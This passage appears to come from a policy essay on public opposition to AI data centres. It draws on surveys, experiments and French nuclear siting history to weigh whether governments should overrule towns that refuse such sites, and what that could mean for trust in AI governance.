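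Money may also address the wrong complaint. In a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, expected effects on quality of life counted about twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support for data centers, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Quality of life could include noise, traffic, pollution, jobs and how the place feels, as *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, explains. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (June 2026) reported that 58.8% of people would think about higher energy or water prices and 26.7% about tax revenue.

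Researchers disagree about whether people are judging the building or the industry behind it. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard survey, found that Americans weigh data centres much like other large industrial projects. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reports a randomised experiment that compared data centres with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three but judge data centres by their view of the AI industry as a whole. If this is right, much of the objection would remain even with a new school or a quieter cooling system. Opinion may also have changed between the two studies, because support in the Harvard survey was still about 40%.

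Better information alone seems unlikely to change many minds. In a December 2025 survey for *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) told 2,247 American voters how much water and electricity a Microsoft data centre had used. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools, and another third that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes. Opposition was above 60% in all three groups.

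The Rainey Center, an American policy group, reached a much more hopeful conclusion by reading favourable statements to voters and asking whether they had become more supportive. After a statement about water recycling, 37% said they were more supportive and 6% said they were less so. A statement about local jobs and community funds drew similar answers. But people may say an argument has moved them to be agreeable, and nobody in the poll heard the other side. Clark and Halsey's comparison of separate groups is a stronger test.

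#### Who runs it and who backs it

Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, varied the features of imaginary data centres in respondents' own communities in Germany. The operator's nationality had the largest effect, according to Heering's (2025) summary. People strongly preferred German or European companies to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. Mentioning digital sovereignty only slightly increased support for building more data centres. A European government that overrules a town might therefore gain more by choosing the operator carefully than by giving speeches about sovereignty.

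The politician behind a project can matter too. In a POLITICO poll, Americans' views changed noticeably when the question linked data centres to President Trump, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*. If Trump overrode a town, many people would probably judge the decision by their opinion of him, even if the hearings had been careful.

These experiments varied the description, the operator and the price, but none tested whether residents would accept a data centre more readily after a hearing, or if a council instead of a minister approved it. The Swiss and Swedish studies are still the closest evidence on either question.

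### From answers to conduct

The waste company later promised Wolfenschiessen yearly payments, and in 1994 a majority of the village's voters agreed to host the repository. The canton's voters then refused the project in 1995 and again in 2002, and nobody built it. The survey had suggested that only a quarter of the village would accept the repository with payment, so it was a poor forecast of the village's vote. The vote does not refute crowding out, though, because residents had since had a year to argue about the repository and the real money was for the village.

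The Swedish experiments allow a more direct check because Esaiasson and colleagues used the choice between charity and a party in both imagined and real decisions. The table shows how much each factor changed acceptance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Decision | Effect of a direct vote | Effect of getting the preferred result |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined, vote compared with experts | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| Real money, vote compared with experts (two experiments) | 0.04 and −0.04 | 0.18 and 0.26 |
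| Imagined, vote compared with representatives | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Real money, vote compared with representatives | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Students who imagined losing were much less willing to accept the decision than students who really lost. Procedure made little difference to acceptance in either setting. The imagined versions had only 57 and 65 participants, and classmates who have to stay together may forgive quickly. Still, polls probably overstate how strongly people would resist a decision that went against them.

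In March 2026, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) found that about 10% of 2,187 respondents supported both a ban on data centres and a new one in their own county, and attributed this to confusion. Some of these people may instead want fewer data centres nationally but prefer their county to collect the taxes if one is coming anyway.

Nearly everyone polled is answering hypothetically, since only 8% of Americans live near a data centre, according to Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). In a Pew survey, people who live near one gave much the same answers as everyone else. This could mean that people can predict how they would feel about living near a data centre, or that opinions come from the national debate. The polls correctly predicted the direction of the local votes in November 2026, nearly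 all of which went against data centres. They are much weaker evidence of what a town would do if it lost its right to refuse and received $10,000 per resident.

### Before overruling a town

Because people care most about the result, a government is more likely to change minds by altering the project than by improving the hearings. A hearing gives opponents part of what they want if it can lead to moving the buildings or capping noise at night. Otherwise, it may make the process look fairer without making the decision easier to accept.

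Timing also matters. Moving the decision to a minister after a council has voted no is like making a class vote again until it gives the answer the teacher wants. A government that expects to overrule towns should first publish its criteria, including when it will step in, and apply them even to sites it would rather not defend. Krütli warns that people may remember an unfair procedure for a long time, which suggests that breaking a rule at one site could make the next siting harder.

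Payment is riskiest when officials offer individuals cash just before a vote, because it then looks most like a bribe. Once the government has taken away the town's right to refuse, the money can no longer buy consent, and residents may see it as compensation or as an attempt to keep them quiet. No study here tested that situation. Paying the community under a published formula that applies to every host seems the safest choice.

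Officials should also explain their reasons in person. In a separate survey experiment and case study, Esaiasson and other colleagues found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. But this worked only if people believed the politicians had paid attention, and people who did not get the decision they wanted found that hard to believe. Listening will therefore probably improve a government's standing more with onlookers than with the town it overrules.

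## Do the nuclear lessons apply to data centres and to trust in AI governance?

Most of the evidence on overruling towns comes from nuclear reactors and their waste. A large AI campus uses about as much electricity as a reactor produces, but the two have little else in common. Some differences make the French example harder to copy, and others give governments less reason to try.

### A state utility and private firms

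EDF belonged to the French state, so the public received its profits and bore the consequences of its mistakes. A voter angry with EDF could vote against the ministers who directed it. Fulton (2026), in *Five Steps Local Communities Can Take To Deal With Data Centers*, compares a data centre to a power line or power station, except that a private technology company owns it instead of a public agency or a regulated utility. A utility has to serve every customer in its area at prices a regulator approves. The owner of a data centre has no such duty to its neighbours, so a town that gives way to a data centre does so partly for the benefit of the owner's shareholders.

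French residents noticed this difference at Fouju, where an Emirati fund is the main investor. *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025) is the independent guarantors' summary of the consultation there. Participants agreed that digital sovereignty was important, but some doubted that a campus with mostly foreign shareholders would add much to it. Others feared an investment bubble and pointed out that no future operator had yet made a firm commitment.

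In the 1970s the French state promoted, owned and regulated reactors, which encouraged the secrecy that later damaged trust. A government has less reason to hide the faults of privately owned data centres, though France's public investment bank is a shareholder at Fouju.

### Cheap power and disputed benefits

French households could see what they gained from reactors. According to Works in Progress, they pay significantly less for electricity than people in neighbouring countries. But data centres seem to be pushing bills up in parts of the United States. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26 and $329 for 2026–27, and PJM's market monitor attributed most of the first jump to data centres.

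*No Buildout For Billionaires*, Local Progress' campaign guide for local officials, reports that transmission for data centres cost customers in seven of PJM's 13 states $4.4 billion in 2024. It also cites a projection that customers' rates across PJM will rise by 30–60% by 2030. The group wants to stop data centres, so the projection is probably at the high end. Politicians still take the problem seriously. In July 2026 the White House expected 23 governors to sign a pledge to protect households from data centres' power costs (Rowe, 2026, *WATCH LIVE*).

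The benefits of AI itself are in dispute too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on interviews with 1,320 American adults in June and July. Of those adults, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas of life where more people expected AI to help than to harm.

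But most French people also opposed building more reactors while EDF was building them, and many came to value the fleet only when gas became expensive. American opinion of data centres could improve in the same way if AI brought benefits that people could see.

### What the host gets

A data centre can pay as much tax as a nuclear power station, but it employs far fewer people. Insee (2026) counted more than 1,450 employees at the Dampierre plant on the Loire, and nearly 3,900 jobs once suppliers and the spending of workers' families are included. The developer of a million-square-foot data centre in Imperial County, California, promises 100 permanent jobs (Brennan, 2026, *Imperial County approved a massive data center. Then it changed its mind*).

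| | Permanent jobs on site | Tax each year |
|---|---|---|
| Dampierre nuclear plant | More than 1,450 | – |
| Flamanville's nuclear industry | – | Nearly €27 million to the commune |
| Imperial County data centre | 100, after 2,500 in construction | $28.7 million, not all of it for the county |
| Fouju AI campus | 300–500 | Several million euros, very uncertain |

The Flamanville figure comes from L'Express' *Energie : le pactole des communes* (2026), and the developers' figures are promises. In a January 2026 survey of 8,512 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that more people rated data centres' economic effects as mostly positive than as mostly negative.

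The lack of jobs matters because French plants gained local defenders by employing people, some of whom sat on the local councils. A hundred technicians at a data centre would have much less influence on a county's politics. Reactors without the French tax system may not have had a lasting effect either. *Local labor market effects of nuclear power plants* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2025) compared American places that got a plant with places where utilities planned one and then cancelled it. Construction raised local employment and wages, but the gains faded.

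### What it would cost to match the French payments

In 2012 councils in the 19 French nuclear communes gave residents about €450 each in subsidies or benefits, compared with €35 on average in France. The difference is €415 per resident. Matching it in a village of 650 people, such as Fouju, would cost

€415 × 650 = €269,750 a year.

That would increase the village's budget by about 40%. The campus would cost €30–50 billion, according to Assemblée nationale records of a question about the project. Forty years of payments would be about 0.02% of that cost at €50 billion and about 0.04% at €30 billion.

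The €415 covers only what councils passed on to residents and local groups, so it leaves out most of what reactors brought, including the value of the jobs. Flamanville's tax revenue comes to about €17,000 a year for each of its 1,600 residents. The same rate in Fouju would cost €11 million a year. French prices have also risen by roughly a quarter since 2012.

It also leaves out the neighbours. The group of communes that includes Fouju compares its finances with those of groups of 36,000 to 42,000 people, which suggests it has about 40,000 residents. Paying each of them €415 would cost €16.6 million a year. Over forty years, that would come to about 1.3% of a €50 billion budget, roughly sixty times the cost of paying the village alone.

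Communauté de communes Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's draft *Projet de pacte financier et fiscal* (2026) would have Fouju keep a third of its recurring revenue from the campus and pass two-thirds to the group of communes. If the village collected €3 million a year, it would keep €1 million, or about €1,500 per resident. The other €2 million would come to about €50 for each person in the group.

Under the draft, the group would also compensate the other communes for lost state grants. The campus will make the whole group count as richer under the grant formula, so villages with no data centre would receive less.

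Nobody knows how much tax revenue there will be to share from the Fouju campus, because it depends on the final cost and on which equipment is taxable. The state has halved the taxable value of industrial sites and compensates local authorities for the lost revenue, but it reduced that compensation in its 2026 budget. Villages with EDF nuclear plants could plan around a state company for forty years, while Fouju's income will depend on private tenants and changing tax rules.

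A company could easily afford to match the French payments, but that might not win people over. According to the survey by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, the median American who didn't already support a local data centre wanted a single payment of $10,000, roughly twenty years of the French payment. In Matthews, North Carolina, a proposed data centre would have funded half the city's budget. The mayor told Fortune (2026) that messages from residents ran "999 to one against", and the developers withdrew.

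### Accidents, noise and water

In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, far more than opposed a nuclear power plant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The gap is surprising, because a data centre can't contaminate a region as a reactor can.

The harms from a data centre are smaller than those of a nuclear accident, but they are constant. Fear of an accident can fade after years without one, but a neighbour who hears cooling fans every night has no reason to get used to them. Local Progress says a single site can use 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a town of 50,000 people, though many use far less. Residents can check these harms themselves, for example by using a sound meter to find out whether an operator is keeping its promise about noise,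 whereas they cannot verify the odds of a meltdown. A government that published such measurements could earn trust faster than the French nuclear authorities did.

The dangers of AI itself depend little on where a data centre is built. If a model trained in one town helped criminals commit fraud, the victims could live anywhere. The host community has no more at stake in those dangers than anyone else, so its consent can't substitute for the public's. An AI disaster could still turn people against data centres everywhere, just as the Chernobyl explosion damaged French trust in French officials.

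### Many sites that can move

A nuclear power station needs stable ground and a great deal of cooling water, and France put its plants in just 19 communes. The United States already has more than 5,500 data centres, according to Local Progress, which says companies apply for permits in several places at once, knowing that some will refuse. One town's refusal therefore does the country little harm, and few towns have the only suitable site, which would let them hold out for an enormous payment.

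This weakens the case for override, with two exceptions. The largest AI campuses need a gigawatt or more, which few places on the grid can supply. And a developer can move a project only if some towns still agree to host it, which was far from certain after the local votes of November 2026.

Movable sites also have a drawback for residents. A company that leaves an organised town will look for one less able to resist, much as nuclear planners did. It can also threaten to leave when negotiating for lower taxes or weaker noise limits.

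### A centralised state and a federal one

A single government backed the French nuclear programme, and opponents had few ways to stop it. In the United States, the president supports data centres while many states restrict them. By summer 2026 even Texas had paused permits for large ones, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported. Fulton cites a Lincoln Institute of Land Policy count showing that 38 states offer incentives for data centres and 28 are considering ending those incentives.

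Fulton still expects states to take over some local decisions eventually, as they usually do for land uses that are necessary but unpopular. The Reason writer Christian Britschgi doubts it, since state politicians now agree with the towns. Fulton's forecast depends on voters concluding that data centres are necessary, which they have not done yet.

In France, opponents who could change nothing seem to have partly adjusted their views to what looked inevitable. Americans elect a new House every two years and can sue, petition and vote at several levels, so few decisions look final. Overriding local consent in the United States would probably lead to less resignation than in France and more attempts at repeal, as in Ontario. The French record is a better guide for France and England, where one government can still impose a site and keep it in place.

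### An oil shock and a race with China

After the 1973 oil shock, everyone in France who bought fuel could see the cost of depending on imported oil, and reactors reduced that dependence. American officials justify data centres mainly by the race with China, which has no agreed end and doesn't show up in people's bills. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 38 percentage points more Americans expect AI to harm the country in its competition with China than expect it to help. Those who expect harm may be wrong, but a government that overrules a town for the sake of this race can't count on the public to share its reasons.

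Urgency also led France to plan for up to 170 reactors, about three times as many as it built. AI companies' forecasts could be wrong too, in either direction. Surplus reactors proved useful forty years later, when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, but the chips in a surplus data centre would be out of date within several years, leaving a building and a grid connection.

### How quickly opinion turned

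American support for data centres fell faster between 2025 and 2026 than French support for reactors rose after 2020. In *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), Change Research asked voters about building them across the United States. Most other pollsters asked about people's own area. They include Public First, which surveyed 2,007 adults for *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centres, and Decision Desk, whose results appeared in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

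| Pollster and date | Where | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | Across the US | 65% | 14% |
| Change Research, December 2025 | Across the US | 45% | 42% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Own area | 21% | 49% |
| Gallup, March 2026 | Own area | 27% | 71% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Across the US | 36% | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Own area | 14% | 61% |
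| Public First, August 2026 | Own community | 26% | 46% |
| Decision Desk, reported September 2026 | Near home | – | 69% |

Only figures from the same pollster are comparable. Gallup and Annenberg polls taken at almost the same time differed by 22 points on opposition, mostly because about 30% of Annenberg's respondents took neither side and hardly any of Gallup's did. Opinion may also be less settled than the totals suggest. E&E News' *The tech industry’s political maze on AI data centers* reported that a POLITICO poll found national opinion still open to persuasion.

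Anger at data centres could affect how people see AI governance in at least three ways: through political parties, distrust of companies and regulators, or laws that opponents get passed.

### Through parties

West Germany is the clearest example of siting disputes changing national politics. Citizens' groups formed to oppose nuclear projects such as Wyhl and Gorleben helped found the Green party in 1980. The Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983 and the government in 1998. A law to end nuclear power followed in 2002, more than 25 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

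The Greens grew because all the established parties supported reactors and because the German voting system gives seats to any party with 5% of the vote. American elections make it very hard for a new party to win seats, and the existing parties can take in opponents of data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed a local data centre. Anger over data centres is therefore more likely to change both parties than to create a new one. Fulton, who has followed planning disputes for decades, had never seen a land use issue influence a national election as data centres did in 2026.

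The Star's *A backlash against data centres is spilling into French municipal election races* (2026) covered the dispute over a data centre at Le Bourget in March. The incumbent mayor trusted the state's assessment of the project and hoped its waste heat would warm half the town's homes. Three months after the election, the town hall withdrew the building permit.

Politicians don't always lose votes over unpopular buildings. *Is local opposition taking the wind out of the energy transition?* (2024) compared twenty years of wind turbine construction with regional election results across Italian municipalities. Left-wing regional governments gained votes where developers built turbines, while Ontario's Liberals lost them. This may be because left-wing Italian voters wanted wind power. Few American voters now want data centres enough to reward a politician for one.

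These votes are about buildings, and they would affect AI governance only if politicians who won by opposing data centres also voted for stricter AI laws, or if voters began to judge AI policy by what happened in their town. The Congress elected in November 2026 will be the first good test.

### Through distrust

Anger at data centres does not appear to be spreading to AI in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between spring and summer 2026, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be chance.

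The surveys rule out a large effect over four months, but they could miss a small one. If a quarter of the newly opposed had also begun to want more AI regulation, total support for it would have risen by only about 3 points, too little to detect in surveys of this size. Distrust might also take longer to spread, as it seems to have done in France, where most of the public's doubts about Chernobyl built up after 1986.

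The demand for regulation is also older than most of the opposition to data centres. In December 2025, *Views of AI and data centers* (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025) found strong support in both parties for more AI regulation. Distrust of the companies goes back further. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. A month earlier, 65% of voters had supported building data centres across the country. Americans could therefore distrust AI companies without opposing their data centres, and the fights over sites can't have caused that distrust, because they came later.

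Groups that oppose data centres more also tend to want more AI regulation. Among Democrats, who were the most opposed, 80% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans. But Democrats generally favour regulating companies, so party could explain both answers. These group percentages also can't show whether the same individuals hold both views.

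Dislike of AI could instead be driving opposition to data centres. Public First's poll supports this. Americans favoured building more data centres for online banking and video streaming by 42% to 24%, but opposed building more for training AI by 33% to 31%. Seb Wride, the firm's head of research, concluded that developers face a wider argument about how fast to move on AI, rather than ordinary resistance to a large building.

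Annenberg's figures suggest that pessimism about AI plays a more limited role in opposition to data centres. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But the two groups opposed data centres at similar rates, 64% and 60% respectively. If pessimism were the main reason for the opposition, heavy users should oppose data centres much less.

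The two results are compatible. Naming AI makes a data centre less popular, but most of the recent rise in opposition seems to have come from concerns about the buildings. Some worries about AI, such as privacy and jobs, may also persist among people who use it. Annenberg found that people who use AI are more optimistic overall, but that expectations about privacy and jobs were strongly negative.

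None of this shows how people react when a government overrules their own town. Finding out would require surveying the same residents before and after an override, with questions about trust in AI companies and regulators. A national poll could miss even a severe loss of trust in one town, as the French barometer would have missed one at Golfech.

### Through laws that opponents win

Disputes over data centre sites have already produced many laws, including moratoria, new zoning and rules on who pays for power. These laws govern buildings rather than models, so they affect AI only indirectly. A moratorium limits how much computing power a company can build in one place, but it doesn't make the company test a model before releasing it.

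French nuclear history suggests that such laws can expand over time. After the fight at Golfech, the prime minister encouraged local information committees, and the law now requires one for every major nuclear site. Opponents failed to stop the reactors, but they gained a permanent way to question the operator.

Disputes over data centre sites could similarly become demands for a say over AI. The most direct evidence comes from Fouju, where people who came to discuss a building site asked for a national moratorium on data centres and a citizens' convention on digital technology. Durand and Gillard recommended that the state respond to these requests and open a debate on the kind of society that the technology implies. However, the participants were self-selected, and attendance peaked at 135 people, including officials, company representatives and campaigners who may already have held these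 views.

Such laws could also calm the dispute, because households that no longer fear paying for a data centre's power have one less reason to be angry with the developer or the government. Opponents' victories might then protect trust in AI governance, as long as people saw that someone had listened.

### The case for overruling towns

Supporters of overriding local consent argue that AI will affect a country's military and economic strength, and that a country can't lead in AI without data centres to train and run models. Daniel Castro, ITIF's president, compares data centres to the highways that made cars useful. A few hundred councils, each protecting its own residents, could together leave a country dependent on foreign computing power without any of them intending it.

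Opponents can answer that national security requires data centres to be somewhere safe, but seldom in one particular town. A government can use its own land or look for a willing host first. The security argument becomes much stronger if almost every town refuses, which is a real possibility after the local votes of November 2026.

Speed is a second argument, since a company that waits a year for a permit could fall behind its competitors. But a fast decision can be easy to overturn. Imperial County's supervisors approved a key step for the data centre there in April 2026. In June, after months of protest, they declared a 45-day moratorium, and the developer said he would sue. The English government took six months to admit that it had approved the Iver data centre on faulty reasoning. A government could also save time without overruling anyone by using a standard design and pre-screened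 sites, as EDF did.

The third argument is that each town has a reason to refuse even when the country as a whole would gain. In Public First's poll, opponents of data centres for training AI outnumbered supporters by 2 points when the question was about America, but by 20 points when it was about people's own community. The questions differed in other ways too, so the 18-point gap is only a rough measure of how much people want data centres to be built elsewhere.

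Paying the host could close part of this gap, and developers can probably afford it, judging by the French figures. But some people in the University of Virginia survey would not accept any realistic sum, so even a large offer would leave some people opposed. Supporters of override can fairly argue that a government should not have to give up when its generous offer fails. The other two points are harder for them to answer, because the country as a whole is also divided on AI training.

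### The case for letting towns refuse

Opponents of override also argue that local refusal is one of the few checks the public has on AI, an argument that hardly applied to reactors. The public doesn't vote on which models a company trains, and two-thirds of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate them. But residents can oppose an AI company's data centre at a zoning hearing and win. Local Progress argues that companies depend on getting approvals quickly and quietly, so councils that use all their powers can make them change their plans.

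Local refusal is a crude check on AI. A council can block a data centre, but models trained elsewhere will still reach its residents. Most zoning rules don't distinguish data centres that train AI from those that store bank records, although the public does. Towns with lawyers and spare time are also likely to refuse more effectively than poor ones, so a general right to refuse may push data centres towards the people least able to object. A government that chose sites by published criteria could share the burden more fairly.

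Even a crude check gives people bargaining power, though. Fulton finds developers more willing to make concessions now that they expect resistance, and campaigners at Iver won binding environmental measures by challenging a permit. These gains concern buildings, but companies that need the public's permission to build have reason to care what the public thinks of their products.

Opponents also warn that overruling towns will turn anger at a developer into distrust of government. French national surveys offer some reassurance, since they show no lasting fall in trust matching the years when the state imposed reactors. But most French people lived far from a reactor and had little reason to follow the disputes, while data centres were a national election issue in the United States in 2026. Many Americans who live far from one would probably hear about an override and judge it.

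A government that takes siting decisions away from towns could answer the argument about checks by replacing that check, in the same law, with a stronger public say over how companies develop and use AI. None of the fast-track measures in West Virginia, France or England does this.
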